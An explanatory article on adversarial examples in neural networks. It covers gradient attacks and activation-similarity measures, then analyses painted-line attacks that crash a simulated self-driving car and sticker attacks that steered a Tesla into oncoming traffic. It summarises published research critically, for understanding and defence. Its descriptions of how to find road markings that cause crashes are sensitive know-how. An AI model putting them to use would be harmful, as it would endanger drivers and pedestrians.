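# Adversarial inputs that make a neural network's activations resemble those of a different training situation

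## What does it mean for one input to look like another inside a network?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model makes a mistake a person would not. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a review of the field by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), reproduces the best-known case, in which an image classifier recognised a photograph of a panda but labelled it a gibbon, with high confidence, after a change too small to see.

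An altered input sometimes causes a wrong output by producing internal activity much like that of a quite different situation from training. This seems to have happened when Boloor and colleagues (2019) painted black lines on a simulated road, and a driving network that should have turned right responded as it does in a left turn. Researchers measure the similarity of internal activity in several ways that can give conflicting results, so whether a given attack fits this description can depend on the measure.

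### Layers, activations and internal codes

A neural network turns an input into an output through a sequence of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit outputs one number, its activation. A typical unit multiplies the incoming numbers by learned weights, adds the products, and replaces a negative total with zero. A layer's activations for one input form a list of numbers, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point. That point is the layer's representation of the input, or its internal code.

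Caffenet, an image classifier from 2014, takes in 154,587 numbers (three colour values for each of 227 × 227 pixels), according to *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao and colleagues, 2016). One of its middle layers has 64,896 activations, and FC7, a layer near the end, has 4,096. A photograph is therefore a point in a 4,096-dimensional space at FC7 and a point in a different space at every other layer.

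The last step of a classifier is much simpler than the steps before it. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) write *h* for the vector of activations that reaches this step. For each class *c*, the network computes a score, ⟨*w_c*, *h*⟩ + *b_c*, which is a weighted sum of these activations plus a constant. The class with the highest score becomes the label. A driving network can end in the same kind of weighted sum, but with a steering angle as the result instead of class scores.

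### Perturbations and their bounds

The difference between the altered input and the original is the perturbation. The error is interesting only if the perturbation is small, or at least irrelevant to a person, so researchers set a perturbation bound, the largest change they allow. Often the bound applies to each pixel, so any number of pixels may change, but none by more than ε. Digital images usually store brightness in steps from 0 to 255. Sabour and colleagues mostly allow a change of 10 steps, and Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, allow 8.

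An attacker who knows the network's weights can find a good perturbation using gradients, which are also used to train the network. The loss measures how wrong the output is, and its gradient gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction in one step. Su and colleagues take ten smaller steps of 2/255 and move the image back within the bound whenever it leaves. This can reduce the accuracy of a network with ordinary training to 0%. A targeted attack works the same way but lowers the loss for a wrong label that the attacker has chosen.

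Adversarial training is a defence that runs an attack on the network during training and teaches the network to give the correct output for the altered inputs the attack generates. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on altered and unaltered images in equal proportion, while Su and colleagues trained only on altered ones.

### How a thousand small changes add up

Changes too small to see can add up to a large change inside a network. Suppose a unit adds up 1,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, each multiplied by a weight of +1 or −1, without replacing negative totals with zero. Images of one class typically bring the unit to −5, and images of another class typically bring it to +5. If we take an image of the first class, brighten every pixel whose weight is +1 by 0.01, and darken every pixel whose weight is −1 by 0.01, each pixel adds 0.01 to the total. The total rises by 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, from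 the typical value of the first class to that of the second, although each pixel has changed by only a hundredth of its range.

Goodfellow and colleagues show that, in general, with a bound of ε, *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, the activation can shift by ε*mn*. Under the same bound, the shift grows with the number of pixels. A unit that summed all 154,587 of Caffenet's inputs in this way would move by about 1,546.

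Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because the contributions mostly cancel. If each of the 1,000 pixels randomly goes up or down by 0.01, the typical total is 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.3. For the same reason, training on noisy images does little to protect a network against adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on images of handwritten digits with random noise added, and it still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% without the noise.

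If a model is a single weighted sum, the arithmetic fully explains how it fails. Goodfellow and colleagues took such a model, which told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, and raised the error to 99% by changing each pixel by 0.25. The change is visible, though people can still read the digits. They argued that deep networks fail for the same reason, because they behave almost like weighted sums near any one image, but later evidence counts against this. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption and found that an image and its adversarial counterpart lie in different linear regions of the network, with more bends along the adversarial direction than along a random one. The thousand-pixel sum therefore shows how tiny changes can accumulate, but it doesn't fully explain what happens over many layers.

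Making a whole layer take on the code of another input is much harder than moving one unit, at least when the units have unrelated weights. If we add a second unit to the example, with its own random pattern of +1 and −1, the two patterns agree on about 500 pixels. A change to one of those pixels can raise both units, but a change to any of the other 500 raises one unit and lowers the other. When we try to raise both, each therefore gains about 5 instead of 10. With 100 such units, each gains about 0.8.

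### Measuring the likeness of two codes

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two codes, found by subtracting them unit by unit, squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root. The raw distance is hard to interpret on its own, since activations may run into the hundreds in one network and stay below 1 in another. Sabour and colleagues, who alter a source image so that its code copies that of a guide image, therefore divide the distance between the altered image's code and the guide's by the original distance between the source's code and the guide's. A ratio of 1 means the altered image is no closer to the guide than the source was, and 0 means its code matches the guide's exactly. Any ratio below 0.5 guarantees that the altered image's code is closer to the guide's than to the source's. They also compare the altered image's distance from the guide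 with how far apart the codes of ordinary images in one class usually are.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two codes and ignores their lengths. The codes (3, 4) and (6, 8) are 5 apart in Euclidean distance, but they point the same way, so their cosine is 1, the maximum. The two measures can also disagree in practice. Su and colleagues found that attacked images had codes pointing almost exactly towards the average of a wrong class, but with lengths that varied from class to class.

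A given distance may also be large in a crowded part of the space and small in an empty one. Counting shared neighbours avoids this problem. Sabour and colleagues find the three images whose codes lie closest to the altered image's code and the three closest to the guide's, then count how many images appear in both sets. They also rank the altered image against every training image with the same label by average distance to the three nearest neighbours. This ranking is meant to catch codes that lie fairly close to a guide's but that no natural image would produce.

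The remaining method reconstructs a picture from a network's code. In *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the network's code for the picture is close to a chosen code. Penalties on extreme brightness and abrupt variation keep the result from looking like static. They recover the original image almost exactly from the first few layers, but the 4,096-unit layers near the end yield parts that resemble the original's in a different arrangement, sometimes with several copies of the same animal. Reconstructing an adversarial image from its code shows whether the result looks more like the source or the guide. But many pictures share nearly the same late code, and the penalties influence which of them the method finds, so one reconstruction shows only one of the pictures that fit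 the code.

All of these measure how similar the network's responses to two inputs are, but the inputs may not look similar to a person. Computer-vision researchers had often used the Euclidean distance between two images' codes to estimate how different the images look. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that this cannot be right if a person cannot tell two images apart but their codes belong to different classes.

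### Output, late layers, early layers

A claim that a network "mistook" one thing for another may be about its output, its activations in the last layers, or those in earlier layers as well. Each version of the claim needs different evidence.

A matching output is the easiest kind of resemblance to produce. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced images that people could not recognise as anything, but that classifiers labelled as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence. The outputs matched those for real objects, but a matching output alone is very little evidence of how the network produced it.

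In a classifier, a match in the last layer follows almost automatically from a match in the output. The reason is a regularity that Papyan and colleagues named neural collapse, after they had trained 480 image classifiers on seven datasets and continued well past the point where the networks labelled the training images correctly. For each class *c*, take the average μ_*c* of the last-layer codes of its training images. As training goes on, the codes of a class bunch up around μ_*c*. Measured from the overall average of all codes, the class averages take on equal lengths and spread out at equal angles, and each weight vector *w_c* comes to point the same way as its μ_*c*. A line of algebra then gives the consequence. With the overall average as the origin,

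‖*h* − μ_*c*‖² = ‖*h*‖² − 2⟨*h*, μ_*c*⟩ + ‖μ_*c*‖².

The term ‖*h*‖² is the same for every class, and so is ‖μ_*c*‖², because the averages have equal length. The class with the smallest distance is therefore the class with the largest ⟨*h*, μ_*c*⟩. Since *w_c* points along μ_*c*, that class also gets the highest score, provided the constants *b_c* favour no class. The network therefore chooses the class with the nearest average. If it calls an altered panda a gibbon, the altered panda's code must lie nearer to the gibbon average than to the panda average, so a paper that reports this as a discovery about the attack adds little to the fact that the network chose the wrong label.

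The rule is an idealisation that real networks approach under certain conditions. Papyan and colleagues used the same number of training images for every class, and *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), a study of language models, lists clean labels and long enough training as further requirements. Su and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that the tight bunching does not carry over to test images. A code can also be nearer to one class than to any other and still be far from it, because the region of codes that receive a given label can stretch out without limit. Sabour and colleagues found that when an attack aims only at the label, the resulting code is not close to its nearest neighbours, whereas an ordinary image's code would be. Su and colleagues note that an attack that only pushes a code away from the correct class has no obvious reason to align it with a wrong one, so the close alignment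 they measured does not simply follow from the change of label.

The inference is even weaker for a driving network that outputs a steering angle, because there are no class averages to choose between. The angle constrains the last-layer code only along the direction that the final weighted sum uses, so very different codes can give the same angle.

Resemblance in the early layers is the most informative because the outputs can match without it, so it is useful to find out how early in the network an attack's resemblance begins. A network could process an attacked image normally for most of its depth and make an error only near the end. Su and colleagues found signs of this when they applied the nearest-average rule to early layers, where the attacked images were still assigned to the correct class about 40% of the time. If the first few layers keep nearly the whole image, as the reconstructions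 by Mahendran and Vedaldi suggest, then a small perturbation can hardly make the activations there match those of a different photograph.

### One image, a class average or a kind of situation

The claim also depends on what the altered input is said to resemble. If it is one particular image, then distances, shared neighbours and reconstructions all apply directly. It may instead be the average of a class, which may not match any actual image. Closeness to an average shows that the code has what the class has in common, but not whether it would pass for any real member.

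Or the claim may concern a kind of situation in the training data, such as a left-hand bend. This is the hardest of the three to establish because a driving network trained on steering angles has no label for "left-hand bend", so someone must first sort the training frames into situations. The comparison must also include other frames with the same steering, such as those where the driver steers left to pass a parked van. The attacked frame's code is evidence that the network is treating the road as a bend, and not just steering left, only if it lies closer to the codes for bends than to those for parked vans.

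## How did lines painted on a road make a driving network steer left?

The left-turn claim comes from two papers by one research group. In March 2019, Boloor, He and colleagues reported in *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* that black lines on a simulated road could make a car driven by a neural network crash, and they offered an explanation based on the network's internals. In October 2019, Boloor, Garimella and colleagues added a better search method and more patterns in *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, and repeated the explanation almost word for word. The evidence that the lines cause crashes is strong, at least in the simulator, but the explanation is based on only three video frames.

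### The simulator and its two drivers

Both papers use CARLA, a free simulator of city driving. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) describes two simulated towns, one with 2.9 km of road for training driving systems and one with 1.4 km for testing them. A driving system receives images from a simulated camera on the car and returns values for throttle, brake and steering. Steering runs from −1 (full left) to +1 (full right).

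Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared three driving systems. One was modular, with separate parts for perception, planning and control. Its perception network labelled every pixel as road, sidewalk, lane marking or something else, so anyone could check the labels to see whether it had confused a painted line with a sidewalk. The other two were end-to-end driving models, in which a single network turns the camera image directly into steering, throttle and brake. These networks have no output for "kerb", so researchers have to work out from their activations how they respond to one.

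Boloor's group mainly attacked the end-to-end driver that had learned by imitation. In imitation learning an expert drives, researchers record the camera images and the expert's actions, and training adjusts the network until its outputs match those actions. Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, designed this network. For each frame, they minimise

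(*s* − *s*\*)² + λ(*a* − *a*\*)²,

where *s* and *a* are the network's steering and acceleration, *s*\* and *a*\* are the expert's, and λ sets how much acceleration counts. Training therefore produces a response to a kerb only so far as the response helps to predict what the expert did.

The network receives an image, the car's current speed and a command: follow the lane, go straight, turn left or turn right. It needs the command because the image alone doesn't show which way the car should go at a junction. Each command selects a separate branch of final layers, but all four branches share the layers that process the image.

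The version in CARLA learned from about 14 hours of driving in the larger town, 80% of it by an automated driver with access to the simulator's internal data and the rest by a person. A network trained only on perfect driving may not learn to correct a drift, so Dosovitskiy and colleagues occasionally pushed the steering off course for half a second to two seconds. The training data therefore include frames in which the car is drifting out of position and the driver is steering back.

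The second end-to-end driver learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for progress and penalties for collisions and for leaving the lane. It drove badly even on clean roads. On routes with one turn, it reached the goal in 34% of attempts in the training town and 12% in the unfamiliar town, compared with 89% and 59% for the imitation driver. The painted lines caused infractions with both drivers, and more often with this one, but its infractions are weak evidence about the lines because it failed so easily without them. Boloor and colleagues therefore concentrated on the imitation driver, and started from scenarios that it completed with minimal infractions.

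Researchers still use both the simulator and the network. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists several studies that train driving agents in the same two towns, and *End-to-End Steering for Autonomous Vehicles via Conditional Imitation Co-Learning* (2024) modifies the same branched network.

### The lines and the search for them

The attackers laid a square canvas over a stretch of road, 200 by 200 pixels and as wide as the road, and drew black lines on it. A single line had two adjustable parameters, its position across the road and its rotation. A pair of parallel lines had a third, the gap between them. In October the group also let the two lines rotate independently, which added a fourth. The attack didn't limit how much each pixel could change, and the lines are easy to see. It counts as adversarial because a human driver would take the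 lines for something like skid marks and ignore them.

The group treated the whole drive as a black box. They painted a pattern on the road, let the car drive for 60 to 100 frames at ten frames per second, and computed a score. They could not follow the gradient of the loss, as an attacker can with a still image, because each image depended on how the car had steered up to then and the simulator provided no gradient.

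They tried three scores. In frame *i*, θ_*i* is the steering with the lines present and θ⁰_*i* is the steering on the clean road. The car's positions in those two runs are *p_i* and *p*⁰_*i*. All sums cover the frames in which the painted stretch is in view.

- The steering sum is Σθ_*i*. The search maximises it to crash the car to the right and minimises it to crash the car to the left.
- The absolute steering difference is Σ|θ_*i* − θ⁰_*i*|.
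- The path deviation is the Euclidean distance between the two sequences of positions, √(Σ‖*p_i* − *p*⁰_*i*‖²).

The March paper used the steering sum, which can be misleading when the car recovers. Suppose the lines make the car steer 0.3 too far to the right for five frames, and the network then steers 0.3 to the left for five frames to get back into its lane. The steering sum is 0, as if nothing had happened, while the absolute difference on a straight road is 3. The network had learned to recover from drift, so such cases came up often enough to mislead the search. Left turns added another complication because a successful pattern also changed the throttle, and the car sped up.

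In March, Boloor and colleagues simply swept through the patterns on a grid. At the same spacing, though, two independent lines would take 12,960 runs, at 20 to 40 seconds each. The October paper replaced the grid with Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the maximum of a function that is expensive to evaluate. It fits a statistical model (a Gaussian process) to the scores so far. For every untried pattern, the model gives a predicted score μ and an uncertainty σ, and σ is larger the less the pattern resembles those already tried. The next pattern is the one with the greatest expected improvement over the best score so far, *y*:

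(μ − *y*)Φ(*z*) + σφ(*z*), with *z* = (μ − *y*)/σ,

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution. A pattern with a predicted score 0.3 above the best and an uncertainty of 0.1 has an expected improvement of 0.30. A pattern that the model expects only to equal the best, but with an uncertainty of 1, has 0.40, so the search tries that one first. Each search began with 400 random patterns and went on with 600 that the model chose.

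### What the lines did to the car

The October paper gives these percentages of the 600 runs for each objective and scenario:

| Objective | Right turn: collision | Right turn: opposite lane | Straight: collision | Straight: opposite lane | Left turn: collision | Left turn: opposite lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering sum | 9.5 | 24.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 81.8 |
| Path deviation | 24.0 | 40.2 | 2.5 | 76.2 | 0 | 35.4 |
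| Absolute steering difference | 95.2 | 100 | 7.5 | 77.3 | 0 | 99.8 |

With the absolute difference, 95.2% of right-turn runs ended in a collision, compared with 7.5% on straight roads and none in left turns. These percentages are for lines chosen by the search, and a random line would have much less effect. Bayesian optimisation repeatedly tries patterns similar to those that have already worked, so the 600 runs may include many near-copies of one good pattern. The 95.2% rate still shows that the search could reliably find lines that crash the car in that turn.

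The effect depends heavily on the exact pattern, which suggests the network wasn't reacting to just any black mark on the road. In the March sweep of 375 double-line patterns on a right turn, the strongest all had rotations between 90 and 115 degrees, and narrow gaps worked slightly better than wide ones. The patterns that pushed the steering furthest left also looked very similar to those that caused the most violent collisions.

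The table also suggests that the lines push the car to the left on every kind of road. CARLA's traffic drives on the right, so the opposite lane is always on the car's left. With the absolute difference as the objective, the safe runs and the runs into the opposite lane add up to 100% in all three scenarios, so the car never strayed only to its right. In left turns, it never left the road. Right turns were the easiest to attack, which surprised Boloor and colleagues. Part of the reason may be that a swerve to the left is most dangerous in a right turn, where it carries the car towards the far edge of the road.

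The same ranking appeared in a larger test on the same driver. In *Finding Adversarial Examples for Simulated Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Boloor and colleagues (2020) worked around the missing gradient by recording clean drives and adding coloured rectangles to the frames with a differentiable formula. Their search needed 61 runs of the simulator instead of 1,000. Over 40 stretches of road, they scored each drive in penalty points, such as 2 for a lane violation and 6 for hitting another car. With five rectangles, the average was 9.0 points in right turns, 6.7 in left turns and 4.9 on straight roads. The vulnerability of right turns therefore extends beyond a single corner. But Yang and colleagues measured only the car's behaviour, so their results do not test the internal explanation.

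In October the group also tried hijacking, their term for redirecting the car at a junction without crashing it. They first gave the car the command for the turn they wanted and recorded the steering. Then they restored the original command and searched for lines that made the steering match that recording as closely as possible. A run counted as a success only if the car took the new route and committed no infraction.

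| Original route | Route the attackers wanted | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | Right | 14.8 |
| Straight | Left | 0 |
| Left | Straight | 23.7 |
| Left | Right | 14.3 |
| Right | Left | 1.4 |
| Right | Straight | 25.9 |

These figures are some evidence against the idea that lines put the network into a "left turn" state, since lines that turned the car left at a junction were almost impossible to find. The comparison is imperfect because junctions use other branches of the network, and a left turn across the opposite lane is harder to complete without an infraction than a tight right turn. Still, the lines could make the car swerve briefly to the left but rarely made it complete a left turn.

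### From activations back to pixels

To find out why the lines worked, the group examined the imitation-learning network with DeConvNet, a method Zeiler and Fergus introduced in 2014 that projects chosen activations back to the pixels that produced them.

The network shrinks each camera image to 200 × 88 pixels and passes it through eight convolutional layers. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters (sets of weights) at every position, so each activation is one filter's response to one patch of the image. Based on the layer sizes that Dosovitskiy and colleagues list, the fifth layer has 22 × 9 positions and 128 filters, for a total of 25,344 activations. Each depends on a patch about 29 pixels wide, which covers roughly 5% of the image.

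For each frame, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Feed the frame to the network and record the activations of the fifth layer.
2. Keep the 200 largest and set the rest to zero. This keeps about 0.8% of the layer.
3. Work backwards through the layer. Replace negative values with zero, undo the layer's rescaling of its values, and spread each remaining value over the patch below it in proportion to the filter's weights.
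4. Repeat this for the fourth, third, second and first layers, until the values belong to pixels, and display the result.

Boloor and colleagues chose the fifth layer because deeper layers have too few non-zero activations for the method to work well, and shallower ones do not capture how parts of the scene relate to each other. They kept the largest activations, reasoning that these dominate the network's decision.

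They applied the procedure to three frames:

| Frame | Steering | Brightest parts of the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Right turn, clean road | +0.58 | The curve of the double yellow centre line |
| The same turn with two painted lines | −0.18 | The painted lines |
| Left turn, clean road | −0.24 | The kerb |

Boloor and colleagues speculated from the first two frames that the network had responded to the lines as it would to a kerb. They took the third frame as confirmation, because its reconstruction looked similar to that of the attacked frame. The idea makes geometrical sense, because when a car drives on the right through a left-hand bend, the outer kerb curves across the view just ahead of it, and the expert steers left. Lines painted in the lane could put similar edges in a similar place. They concluded that lines that mimic important road features make effective attacks, and called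 for more diverse training data.

The March abstract makes a stronger claim than the October one. It says deconvolution demonstrates that the attacks succeed by "inducing" activation patterns like those of entirely different scenarios used in training. The October abstract says the attacks "appear to work" by mimicking the activations of different scenarios, and omits the words about training. The evidence didn't change, since both papers show the same three steering values and describe the same three pictures, so the more careful October wording fits the March evidence better too.

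### What three frames can support

Boloor and colleagues compare one frame per condition. They argue that this is enough to find the root cause because the network decides on the current camera image alone. The network does lack memory of earlier frames, but it also receives the speed and a command, as they state elsewhere in the paper. Neither of these inputs reaches the convolutional layers, so the fifth-layer activations for a frame depend only on the image. Their argument therefore shows only that one frame is enough to explain the steering in that frame. The result might differ for the next frame, another pair of lines or another corner, and a crash takes many frames.

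The attacked frame's steering value of −0.18 is close to the left turn's −0.24 and far from +0.58, but this shows only that the outputs were similar. The claim about activations rests entirely on the pictures, which the researchers compared by eye. They did not measure the distance between the codes in the fifth layer or any other. The papers also don't show that the left-turn frame was a training frame. The network drove through that turn in the simulator, and the researchers used both the training town and the test town. The pictures link the attacked frame to, at most, one drive through one left turn, and extending this to "scenarios used in training" is an assumption.

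The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison with lines that failed. The sweep had produced 375 double-line patterns for this turn, and many of them had little effect on the car. A black line on grey asphalt makes strong edges, which tend to produce strong activations, so a harmless pair of lines might appear just as bright in the reconstruction. If so, the brightness doesn't explain why the other pair caused a crash.

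Keeping exactly 200 activations creates a related problem. Boloor and colleagues note that the painted lines stand out in the attacked frame instead of the yellow centre line. But if the centre line produces activations of about 5 in both frames, and the painted lines add 200 activations of about 8, the 200 that are kept will all come from the painted lines. The centre line will then disappear from the picture even though the network responds to it exactly as before.

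The largest activations also need not be the ones that affect steering most. An activation of 10 that later layers multiply by 0.01 contributes 0.1 to the steering value, while an activation of 2 with a weight of 1 contributes 2. Three more convolutional layers, several fully connected layers and the lane-following branch lie between the fifth layer and the steering value. The reconstruction uses none of their weights, so it would look the same if those weights were random.

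### What a deconvolution picture shows

Several later studies found that pictures of this type often show more about the image than about the network's decision. This depends largely on how a method passes values back through units that replace negative totals with zero. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) explains how three methods differ. Ordinary backpropagation, which computes the true gradient, blocks a value if the unit was off when the image went through. DeConvNet ignores whether the unit was on or off and blocks the value if it is negative. Guided backpropagation, a descendant of DeConvNet, applies both rules. If a unit was off and a value of +3 comes back to it, ordinary backpropagation passes on 0 and DeConvNet passes on 3. If the unit was on and −3 comes back, ordinary backpropagation passes on −3 and DeConvNet passes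 on 0. The altered rules produce a cleaner picture, but it no longer shows how the output would change with the pixels.

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) examined what DeConvNet and guided backpropagation pictures show. They projected the output scores of an image classifier, VGG-16, back to the pixels. The true gradient changed a great deal with the choice of class, while the other two pictures hardly changed. They concluded from a mathematical analysis that both methods largely recover the input image, or the parts of it that get through the network's filters, whatever the decision. They also tested an adversarial example, a photograph of a panda altered so that the classifier labelled it a busby, a kind of fur hat. The DeConvNet picture stayed almost the same, so it did not reveal the change that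 someone studying an attack would be looking for.

This result only partly carries over to the driving network, because VGG-16 has max-pooling layers and the driving network has no pooling layers. Max-pooling keeps only the largest activation in each small window. When activations are projected back to the image, values return to the positions of those largest activations, and these positions carry details of the image into the picture regardless of where the projection starts. Nie and colleagues tested this in a small network with random weights, and its DeConvNet picture of a cat was recognisable with max-pooling and noise without it. In the driving network, the only information about the frame that reaches the picture is in the 200 chosen activations, so in this respect its pictures are better evidence than the panda's. Two frames with the same 200 activations would give the same picture.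 But similar pictures may come from quite different activations, because different filters can respond to similar edges and their projections can look alike.

Judging such pictures by eye is risky. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for any method that highlights important pixels. One replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and the other trains the same network on randomly shuffled labels. If the picture depends on what the network has learned, it should change markedly in both cases. The true gradient passed. Guided backpropagation failed, because its pictures stayed the same however many layers were randomised. They also looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no learning. With some other methods, people could still make out the photographed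 bird in the picture after randomisation, although the picture's correlation with the one from the trained network had fallen to zero.

Adebayo and colleagues did not test DeConvNet. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) tested it and seven related methods, and found that all except DeepLIFT give explanations that do not depend on the weights in later layers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, still counts the randomisation result among the strongest empirical arguments against guided backpropagation.

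The same checks would be easy to run for the painted lines, by applying the deconvolution to a driving network with random weights or to one trained with shuffled steering angles. If the lines still stand out and the attacked frame still looks like the left turn, the deconvolution images reflect the contrast of the paint. If the likeness appears only in the properly trained network, it at least depends on something the network learned.

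### A decisive test

Even a reliable picture would leave several explanations open, because more than one of them predicts that the lines produce strong activations and that the car steers left. They differ in which training frames should have codes closest to that of the attacked frame:

| Explanation | Nearest training frames |
|---|---|
| The lines act like the outer kerb of a left-hand bend | Left-hand bends |
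| The lines act like a road edge towards which the car is drifting | Recoveries to the left, on any kind of road |
| The lines drown out the centre line that guides the right turn | Frames with a faint or hidden centre line |
| The lines produce activity unlike anything in training | None that are especially near |

The drift explanation deserves more attention than the papers give it. The network learned from the expert's recoveries to steer away from the edge of the road, and where traffic drives on the right, the nearest edge is usually on the right. This would explain why the network swerves left both on straight roads and in left turns. On this explanation, the lines still act as a kerb, but the network doesn't respond as if it were in a left turn.

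To tell the explanations apart, researchers would run the training frames through the network and record each frame's activations at every layer. Sorting the frames into bends, straights and recoveries would take little manual work, because the simulator records the car's position and can label each pixel as road, sidewalk or lane marking. They would then find the training frames whose activations are closest to those of the attacked frame, and do the same for that view without the painted lines. The comparison has to include frames with the same steering but a different cause, such as recovery from a drift. Each fifth-layer activation covers only a small patch of the image, so a match there could come from a few stretches of kerb-like edge. Only a match across many positions, or in deeper layers, would suggest a whole bend.

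Patterns that failed to cause a crash can serve as the control, ideally the same two lines at another rotation, with the same amount of paint and the same contrast. If these harmless lines bring the code just as close to left-hand bends, the resemblance is real but does not cause the crash. If the resemblance matters, patterns that bring the code closer to left-hand bends should also shift the steering further to the left. The method of Yang and colleagues could supply successful patterns for many stretches of road, so the result need not depend on one corner.

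Measuring distances can only show that resemblance and steering go together. Establishing a cause requires changing the activations and seeing what happens to the steering. Swapping the whole fifth layer between two frames would be useless. The image affects the steering only through that layer, so with the same speed and command, the network must produce the other frame's steering. The swap has to be limited to what a kerb contributes to the activations.

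One way is to render left-hand bends with and without the kerb and subtract the activations. At each position of the fifth layer, this gives a list of 128 differences, one per filter, and their average over the kerb's positions is a direction *d* that stands for "kerb". Now take the attacked frame and the clean frame from the same viewpoint, with activations *h* and *h*⁰ at a position that the lines cover, and replace *h* by

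*h* + (⟨*h*⁰ − *h*, *d*⟩ / ‖*d*‖²) *d*.

This resets the kerb component to its value on the clean road and leaves the lines' other effects in place. If the steering moves from −0.18 back towards +0.58, the lines work largely through the network's response to kerbs. If the car still steers left, they work through something else. Resetting a random direction by the same amount should have little effect, and adding the kerb component to the clean frame should make the car steer left without any paint on the road. To distinguish a left-hand bend from a drift, researchers would repeat the swap with a direction taken from recoveries on straight roads and compare how much of the steering each direction restores.

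## Do other driving systems mistake one road situation for another?

Stickers, stained road surfaces, projected pictures and altered signs have all caused errors in driving systems other than the one that steered by the painted lines. Most of the experiments recorded only what the car did, which is little evidence of why it did it. The clearest evidence comes from systems that map the lane lines before they steer, because researchers can check whether a marking appears on the map as a line, as small stickers did in a Tesla. But none of the studies below compared a network's hidden activations with those from training scenes, so their findings can't confirm or refute the left-turn explanation of the painted lines.

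### Three readings of a wrong manoeuvre

The possible explanations of the painted lines fall under three broader readings, which apply to any marking that makes a car swerve:

- **Mistaken object.** The network responds to the marking as it does to something familiar, such as a lane line or a kerb.
- **Hidden cue.** The marking covers or drowns out whatever the network normally steers by.
- **Disturbed output.** The marking shifts the activations in a direction that happens to change the steering, without resembling anything familiar.

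Mistaking one object for another best fits the idea of one situation resembling another inside the network, though a hidden cue can also make one road resemble another.

A lane map can often distinguish between these readings, unlike a steering angle. Many driver-assistance systems detect the lane lines, then plot a path midway between them and steer along it. If the network mistakes a marking for a line, a new line should appear on the map where the marking is. If the marking hides a cue, a real line should fade or vanish from the map. If the marking only disturbs the output, the mapped lines may bend or shift in a way that matches nothing on the road.

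A lane map is still an output, so it doesn't show what happened in the hidden layers, but it is much more detailed than a steering angle. The map in Tesla's 2018 software had a value at each of 640 × 416 points, so two such maps are far less likely to match by accident than two angles.

### Stickers that became a lane line

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by the Chinese technology company Tencent's Keen Security Lab, describes tests on a Tesla Model S. The researchers had broken into the car's Autopilot computer, so they could feed altered images to the vision network and read the resulting lane map. They did not examine how the network computed the map from the images.

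The researchers first tried to make a real lane line disappear. Heavy noise over the left line erased it from the map, while milder noise changed almost nothing. Patches around a line on a real road also worked, but a driver would notice even the smallest effective ones. The researchers then tried to create a line. Adding three tiny squares to a camera image made the network detect one with high confidence. When they put small stickers on the ground at an intersection, the car followed them as if they continued the line on its right, and drove into the oncoming lane. The map shows whether the network missed a real line or detected a false one.

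Two years later, Jing, Tang and colleagues, in *Too Good to Be Safe*, measured the effect on the same model of car with the same software. They scored each marking by dividing the total strength of the false line on the map by the total brightness added to the image. In five scenes where the map had shown no line on the relevant side, they searched for the rectangle with the highest score. The highest-scoring rectangles were 1 to 5 cm wide and 59 to 133 cm long, and brightened the road by only 7 to 28 steps out of 255.

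The search was expected to find false lines because its score rewards them. But the score doesn't favour a long, narrow mark over a short, wide one that covers the same number of pixels, and the network still responded most strongly to marks with the proportions of a lane line. On the road, stickers turned by 15 or 30 degrees produced a clearly weaker line than straight ones. This comparison is close to the control missing from the painted-lines pictures.

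Jing and colleagues ran the driving test at a crossroads, with the car steering itself at just over 40 km/h. A false line appeared on the map, and the car followed it 5.1 metres off course into the oncoming lane. The real lines stop at a crossroads, so there was no line for the stickers to hide. The mistaken-object reading predicts that a new line will appear where the stickers are and that the car will steer along it.

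Both teams thought the network was, in a sense, too good at detecting lanes. Tencent Keen Security Lab suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly covered lane lines, which would explain why real lines were so hard to erase. A network that can detect a worn line from a few traces may also detect a line where there are only a few marks. Neither team tested this. In a reply that Keen Lab published with the findings, Tesla disputed the danger by saying that a driver can override Autopilot at any time, but it did not explain the lane map.

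The Keen Lab report also describes an attack on Autopilot's wipers, which depended on a network that estimated the probability of moisture on the windscreen. A barely visible change to the image raised that probability from 0.01 to 0.82. The researchers then put a screen in front of a real car. Random black and white dots had little effect, but Worley noise, a pattern used in computer graphics to imitate stone, water or cells, turned the wipers on. The output alone can't show why. The network may have mistaken a watery texture for water, but the researchers also suspected that the camera was too coarse to pick up the dots, which would explain the difference without any likeness to rain.

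### A stained road with its lane lines intact

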